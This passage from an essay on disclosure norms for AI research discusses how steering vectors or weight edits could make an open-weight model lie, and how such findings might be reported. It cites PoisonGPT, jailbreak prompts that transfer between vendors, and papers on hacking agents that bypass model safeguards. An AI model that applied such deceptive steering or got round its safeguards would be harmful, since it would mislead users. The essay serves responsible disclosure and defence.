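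Defenders use published tools to rehearse attacks and write detection rules. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) presents a system that converts attack code into rules that detect the same attack in a computer's logs. Of the 37 flaws examined that already had a published rule, 33 had attack code that was public for a median of 22 days before the first rule appeared. Anyone could have used the code to attack in that time, so the case for publishing attack code is stronger if the researchers release a detection rule on the same day.

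Litvak also suggested that authors build recognisable oddities into their tools. Mimikatz, a program that can forge login credentials, makes them valid for ten years by default, which defenders can easily notice. An interpretability researcher could similarly write model-editing code that leaves a distinctive mark in the altered weights. This could expose careless misusers who don't know the mark is there, though careful ones would remove it.

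### Extending the practice to AI

Several proposals would give AI flaws a reporting system of their own. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, call for three things:

- standard forms for reporting flaws, with rules on how researchers should behave while testing
- disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and protect researchers from legal action
- a shared system for sending a report to everyone it may affect

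They consider the shared system urgent because a prompt that gets past one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models too.

A software flaw is usually something the maker did not intend, but it can be unclear what an AI model is meant to do. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes that developers extend their model cards, which describe a model and its intended uses, and that an independent panel settle disputes about whether a reported behaviour is a flaw. This might let researchers report political slant without an agreed measure of neutrality. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own definitions of political bias, so a researcher could report that a model is biased by its developer's definition. A developer that had promised nothing about politics could reject the same report.

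CERT/CC staff who have coordinated AI cases see AI systems as software and think much of the existing disclosure process applies to them. The process works best when the flaw is in the ordinary code around a model. In 2020 CERT/CC published a notice about a flaw in the models themselves, which lets attackers craft inputs that make almost any classifier trained by the standard method give a wrong answer. Because the flaw affected a whole technique, CERT/CC had no single vendor to notify and no patch to announce. It could only describe the problem and suggest general precautions.

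Companies' reporting channels mostly suit models that the companies run themselves. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty programme in 2023, it excluded complaints about what its models wrote and directed them to a separate form. Anthropic has since offered rewards for prompts that defeat its safeguards across many harmful topics. Both companies can change their models or filters for all users at once. Anthropic's new deadlines cover flaws it finds in other people's software, not reports about its own models.

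### A direction that makes an open model lie

Suppose a researcher finds a direction that makes a popular open-weight model lie convincingly when asked ordinary questions. Nobody has shown this yet, but a publication norm would need a procedure for such a result. The researcher would first check that unrelated vectors do not have the same effect, then try the method on other developers' models to find out whom to notify.

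| Whom to notify | What they could do before publication |
|---|---|
| The model's developer | Confirm the result, publish checksums, test the next version |
| Hosting platforms | Question suspicious copies, prepare a warning |
| Developers who build on the model | Check that they started from an unaltered copy |
| Other developers, if the method works widely | Test models they have not yet released |
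| A coordinator such as CERT/CC | Reach the others and settle a date |

Software vulnerability disclosure has precedents for notifying many parties. CERT/CC tells anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution about a flaw, often including vendors whose products turn out not to have it. When a flaw affects many projects, Anthropic aims to give every maintainer the necessary information before publishing.

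None of these people could patch the copies already downloaded, and the misuse would continue even if they could. A software patch protects victims because the attacker exploits a flaw in the victim's own copy. Someone who uses the lying direction instead modifies their own copy, passes it on, and can refuse any update. In the formula for an attacker's profit, publication would still lower C₀, but no patch would raise θ.

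Without a patch, delaying publication postpones attacks but doesn't prevent them. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) describes a software flaw that takes six months to patch and three months to turn into an attack. If the researchers publish at once, users are exposed for three months. If they give the company six months' notice, the patch arrives before the attacks and users are never exposed. If there were no patch, six months' notice would move the start of the attacks from month three to month nine, and they would still have no definite end.

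The six-month delay could still help, because users move to newer models. If half of a model's users moved to its successor every six months (an invented rate), the delay would halve the number still using the old model when attacks began. But it would not help if the direction worked equally well on the successor. The developer's most valuable use of the notice is therefore to test whether the direction works on the next model before releasing it and, if possible, to train that model differently. Tamper-resistant training has not yet been shown to protect honesty, however.

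CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* includes a step called "Mitigate What You Cannot Fix", which makes up most of the response for a downloaded model. Developers could publish checksums for every official file. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it almost certainly changes if the file does. Users who compared their download's checksum with the developer's list would have detected PoisonGPT, the edited model that Mithril Security uploaded under a misspelt name.

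A matching checksum proves that a file is the original, but not that the model is honest. It also cannot reveal steering applied while the model runs, and it doesn't help people who use the model through a website. Harmless changes such as compression also cause mismatches. Most altered models in circulation are compressed copies, so developers or platforms would need to publish checksums for trusted compressed versions too.

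Platforms could use the notice period to build a detector. However, a detector based on the lying direction would contain that direction, so sending it to hundreds of platforms would be close to publishing it. One trusted organisation could instead run the detector and test models that platforms submit.

An early public warning would also need careful wording. When Project Zero names a product with an undisclosed flaw, an attacker still has to search a large body of code to find it. But a competent programmer could work out roughly what to build from a warning that a direction makes a certain model lie. It would be safer to name the model, warn that altered copies might mislead people, and explain how to check a download.

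Telling more people about a flaw before publication makes a leak more likely, and someone else may find the flaw independently. In 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed a five-day embargo with the organisations that distribute Linux to give them time to prepare patches for a flaw called Dirty Frag. The Decoder reports that other people had independently found the same kind of flaw and published it within hours. No patch was ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day. Rediscovery may be even more likely for a direction that makes a model lie, since anyone with the model's weights and some labelled sentences can look for one.

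The notice period should depend on work that somebody has agreed to do. Waiting six weeks has a clear purpose if the developer plans to release a new model then and can test it. So does waiting a month if a platform needs that long to prepare its checks. A fixed 90-day wait with no such plan would mainly postpone misuse and keep other defenders uninformed.

If a software developer does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic's policy is to turn to an outside coordinator, and to publish when the normal deadline expires. A researcher who finds a flaw in an abandoned open model could do the same, but would gain more by contacting the platforms that still host it.

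## What AI researchers and conferences do now, and what is proposed

Interpretability researchers have no common disclosure deadline like the 45 days that CERT/CC gives software vendors. Authors decide for themselves what to release and usually explain the decision in a short ethics statement. Conference reviewers can object, but only if the authors submit the paper to them.

### Ethics statements in steering papers

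In a sample of ten steering papers from 2025 and 2026, all ten acknowledge that people could misuse steering, and at least seven still release or promise code, vectors or models. The sample is not random and came from a search for ethics statements, which misses papers that have none, so it gives only a rough idea of current practice.

Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, call steering "inherently dual-use" and publish all their code. The code includes a procedure that makes models favour true answers, and someone could try to misuse it by swapping the true and false examples. *First-Order Steering* (2026) also acknowledges dual use and provides its fine-tuned models.

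Some researchers ask people who use their methods to take precautions. Conscientious companies may comply, but propagandists can ignore these requests. *HyperSteer* (2025) warns that bad actors could "bias models towards misleading outputs or malicious persuasion", and recommends audits and human oversight. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, want access controls and monitoring when people use steering outside research. Gurgurov and colleagues write that developers must tell users when an application uses their political steering method.

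Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, describe their experiments as controlled diagnostics, not a recipe for deployment. One of their four kinds of task was to make models give wrong or nonsensical answers that still read normally. They also found a better way to build steering vectors, which raised the average success rate across the four kinds of task from 60 to 86 per cent in one model. Readers can still use this method, even though the paper describes the work as diagnostic.

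A few authors withhold part of their work. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) releases code and prompts but withholds trained vectors and exact settings for any behaviour that could weaken a model's safeguards. The paper's method shortens the search for good settings, so a reader who ran the code could probably recover much of what was withheld. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, releases only vectors that reduce bias, but acknowledges that they could in theory amplify it. Someone who wanted to increase bias would start by reversing the vectors, though that does not always reverse their effect. *SteerCheck* (2026), an audit of how reliable steering is, releases diagnostic code instead of model weights.

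Dang and Ngo (2026) argue in *Selective Steering* that the method limits misuse because it requires direct access to a model's internals, so nobody can apply it to a model that is available only through its developer's interface. This is true of closed models, but every model they tested was a Llama, Qwen or Gemma model with downloadable weights, and one graphics processor was enough for the experiments. Someone who wants to distribute an altered model would have to start from an open-weight one anyway. The requirement mainly excludes ordinary users of closed chatbots, who are more likely to be harmed by a slanted model than to make one.

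### Audits and surveys

Nobody seems to have audited the ethics statements of interpretability papers systematically. The nearest equivalent is by Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, who examined 54 papers on AI agents that break into computer systems. The papers recognised the danger far more often than they did anything about it:

| What the paper reported | Share of papers (per cent) |
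|---|---|
| Measures to protect the experiment, such as an isolated test network | 91 |
| Recognition that others could misuse the agent | 57 |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 15 |
| Code released to the public | 39 |
| Code withheld or restricted for security reasons | 7 |

Nine papers described deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards, and none of them reported telling the model's developer. A further 11 per cent of the papers did not release their full code but printed the attack prompts.

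The audit covers what authors wrote, so it would miss a private warning to a developer. It also concerns a field other than interpretability. But a hacking agent is more obviously dangerous than a steering vector, so interpretability authors probably take no more precautions than these authors did.

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. A majority thought that institutions should review work for potential harms before publication. Supporting review is a weaker commitment than agreeing to withhold one's own code, and opinions may have changed since.

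### What conferences ask for

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tells authors in its *Code of Ethics* to say whether their approach could facilitate harmful deception or help someone influence political processes. It also says that models with a high risk of misuse should come with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept.

NeurIPS has relaxed its rules on where authors discuss harm. In 2020 it required every paper to include a broader impact section. Its *Main Track Handbook* (2026) no longer requires a separate section, but authors must complete a checklist. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), a paper on an unrelated subject, reproduces the checklist's guidance that authors "could" discuss remedies such as restricted release, defences published alongside attacks, and ways to monitor misuse. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers*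 (2023) were firmer, stating that a paper presenting a new attack would be expected to include defences or other mitigations.

Under the handbook, authors who expose a security vulnerability should follow the system owners' disclosure procedures. It is unclear how this applies to a steering direction in an open-weight model. The developer may not regard the direction as a vulnerability, and each person who downloads the model runs a separate copy.

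Other NeurIPS rules promote openness. Authors must supply enough information for others to reproduce their results, and the code of ethics encourages them to make weights and settings accessible for outside scrutiny. An author who withholds a vector's layer and strength may satisfy the advice on misuse but not the advice on reproducibility, and the rules do not specify which takes priority.

The other main AI conferences had similar or looser requirements in 2025. ICML required an impact statement but offered a stock sentence for authors who saw nothing to highlight. ICLR encouraged an ethics statement without requiring one. ACL conferences, which specialise in language technology, used a checklist to ask authors whether they had discussed potential risks. None of the three appears to have set a standard period for warning a model's developer.

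Security conferences go further. According to *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024), the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy expected authors submitting for 2025 to tell vendors about a vulnerability as soon as they discovered it, and considered 45 to 90 days' notice before publication ethical. It could reject a paper if its authors had not done so and gave no convincing reason. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences and found that all six reserve the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. USENIX Security, which has the most detailed rules, requires authors to describe how they reduced the risks or list the risks that remain.

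### What reviewers can enforce

A NeurIPS reviewer who sees an ethical problem can flag the paper for an ethics committee. The committee can comment, but only the program chairs, who run the conference's review process, can reject a paper purely on ethical grounds, and NeurIPS reserves this for extreme cases. The NeurIPS handbook treats failure to discuss dual use as an ordinary, correctable fault, for which the area chair can request a revision or recommend rejection. After publication, the conference can revoke a paper's status and inform the authors' institutions.

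Conferences have rarely rejected papers on ethical grounds. In 2020 the NeurIPS chairs sent 13 technically strong papers to ethics advisers, then rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise them. In 2021 NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds.

NeurIPS lets authors post a paper publicly before or during review, so rejecting the paper does not keep its method secret. The code may already have been online for months when a reviewer asks whether it should be public.

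In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied whether researchers change their work when they resubmit it after an ethics flag. In ICLR's public reviews, reviewers flagged 107 submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. Nishi and colleagues found later public versions of 446 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn. They found no change related to the concern in 217 of these papers, and mainly rewording in another 153. The other 76 (17 per cent) had changes to their methods or procedures, such as restricted access to data.

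Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after their papers were rejected. In most of the 25 review histories that Nishi and colleagues read in full, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, so a new set of reviewers could easily miss it.

The 17 per cent may understate the effect of flags. The study could not count projects that authors abandoned, and it left out accepted papers, whose authors may have made changes as a condition of acceptance. Some flags may also have been mistaken. Most importantly, the flags covered every kind of ethical concern, including privacy and discrimination, so the figure does not measure how authors respond to warnings about misuse in particular.

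### Legal duties on publishers

No law in force in the European Union or the United States appears to target people who publish steering or editing methods. The closest laws apply to people who offer or use AI systems. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use purposefully deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover a company that deployed a covertly dishonest chatbot. The Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, but someone who uploaded an altered model for general use might lose that exemption.

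American law gives considerable protection to researchers who publish their methods. Export controls generally exclude information already public, and in 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A law forcing researchers to withhold a method would probably face a constitutional challenge. People who use an altered model to commit fraud remain liable under existing fraud law.

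Model licences sometimes impose duties that legislation does not. Meta's terms for Llama forbid using the model to create disinformation, and Meta has sent a legal notice over altered copies. But a licence binds people who use or redistribute the model, so it would not normally stop a researcher from describing a method in a paper. Several popular open-weight models also have licences with almost no restrictions.

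### What happened with GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. In February 2019 it released only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters, and withheld the training code and data. It released the second version in May, the third in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

The two Brown University students published their copy of the largest version of GPT-2 in August, after using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Others had kept their copies private. That month, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

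OpenAI used the delay to let four outside research organisations study the larger models under legal agreements. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) reported that people found GPT-2's text convincing and that extremists could fine-tune the model, but there was no strong evidence of misuse so far. With the final version, OpenAI published a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the largest model's text, a rate the company considered too low for the detector to be used on its own.

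The lack of misuse could mean that delaying GPT-2's release worked, or that the model was never very dangerous. The timing is more informative. Withholding the largest model delayed copies by about six months because making one required money and training expertise. Someone with the right code can compute a steering vector in less than a minute, so withholding one would delay others far less.

### Proposals

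The dispute over GPT-2 prompted broader work on publication norms. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, issued six recommendations in 2021:

- Researchers should disclose more about their work and its possible consequences.
- They should make discussion of those consequences a normal part of research.
- Research leaders should review consequences earlier in a project.
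- They should commend staff who identify harmful consequences.
- Conferences and journals should consider in peer review how well authors have engaged with consequences.
- They should set up a separate process for reviewing risky papers.

The recommendations are about process and do not specify what to withhold. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed a sliding scale, with stricter publication requirements for research that reviewers judge to be riskier. Most interpretability papers would require no extra work, but the scale depends on reviewers agreeing about risk, which the biosecurity board found hard even with two papers.

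To make ethics review harder to avoid, Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. An independent ethics reviewer would assess the concern without revealing the earlier review to the paper's new reviewers. They also suggest an ethics review before authors submit the full paper, while the design can still change. Both proposals would add work for conferences that already struggle to find reviewers, and wouldn't affect people who publish only on blogs.

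Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis have argued for applying the life sciences' framework for dual-use research of concern to large language models. This would focus attention on a short list of dangerous capabilities instead of every conceivable harm. The main difficulty, as in biology, would be deciding what belongs on the list.

Toby Shevlane has proposed structured access, in which the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model through a controlled interface, which prevents them from copying or freely modifying it. The interface could allow outside researchers to read activations but block steering towards falsehood. This would suit new models whose weights have not been released, but it cannot restrict models that people have already downloaded. Researchers would also need a developer's permission to investigate its product.

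*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) defends openness, arguing from the history of computer security that systems become more robust when an active research community has access to them. It adds that neglecting researchers will not make them go away. Many AI companies' terms of service discourage people from studying and disclosing flaws, and developers have told some researchers to redact findings.

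This is a strong argument against letting a developer veto publication, particularly of findings that its own model is slanted. It is a weaker argument for releasing everything at once, because downloaded models, unlike most software, may never be patched.

### The options compared

Authors and institutions could combine any of these six options:

| Option | Who acts | What it costs | What would count as failure |
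|---|---|---|---|
| Risk statement | Authors, with reviewers checking | A few hours, or longer if authors test for side effects | The statement mentions dual use but has no effect on the release |
| Notice to developers | Authors, developers and hosting platforms | Weeks of delay and some risk of a leak | Nobody tests the next model or prepares a warning in the time allowed |
| Delayed code | Authors | Slower checking by other researchers, especially those with few resources | Someone rebuilds the code before defenders have used the delay |
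| Withheld artefacts, such as vectors or altered models | Authors, or a body that vets applicants | Results that are harder to verify, and staff to judge requests | Readers easily recreate the artefact, or a copy leaks |
| Detector released with the method | Authors build it and platforms run it | Possibly months of extra research, plus computing time | Platforms do not use it, or a small change to the method defeats it |
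| Prior review | Funders, employers or conferences | Reviewers' time and delays to harmless work | Reviewers miss the risky projects, or authors publish unchanged elsewhere |
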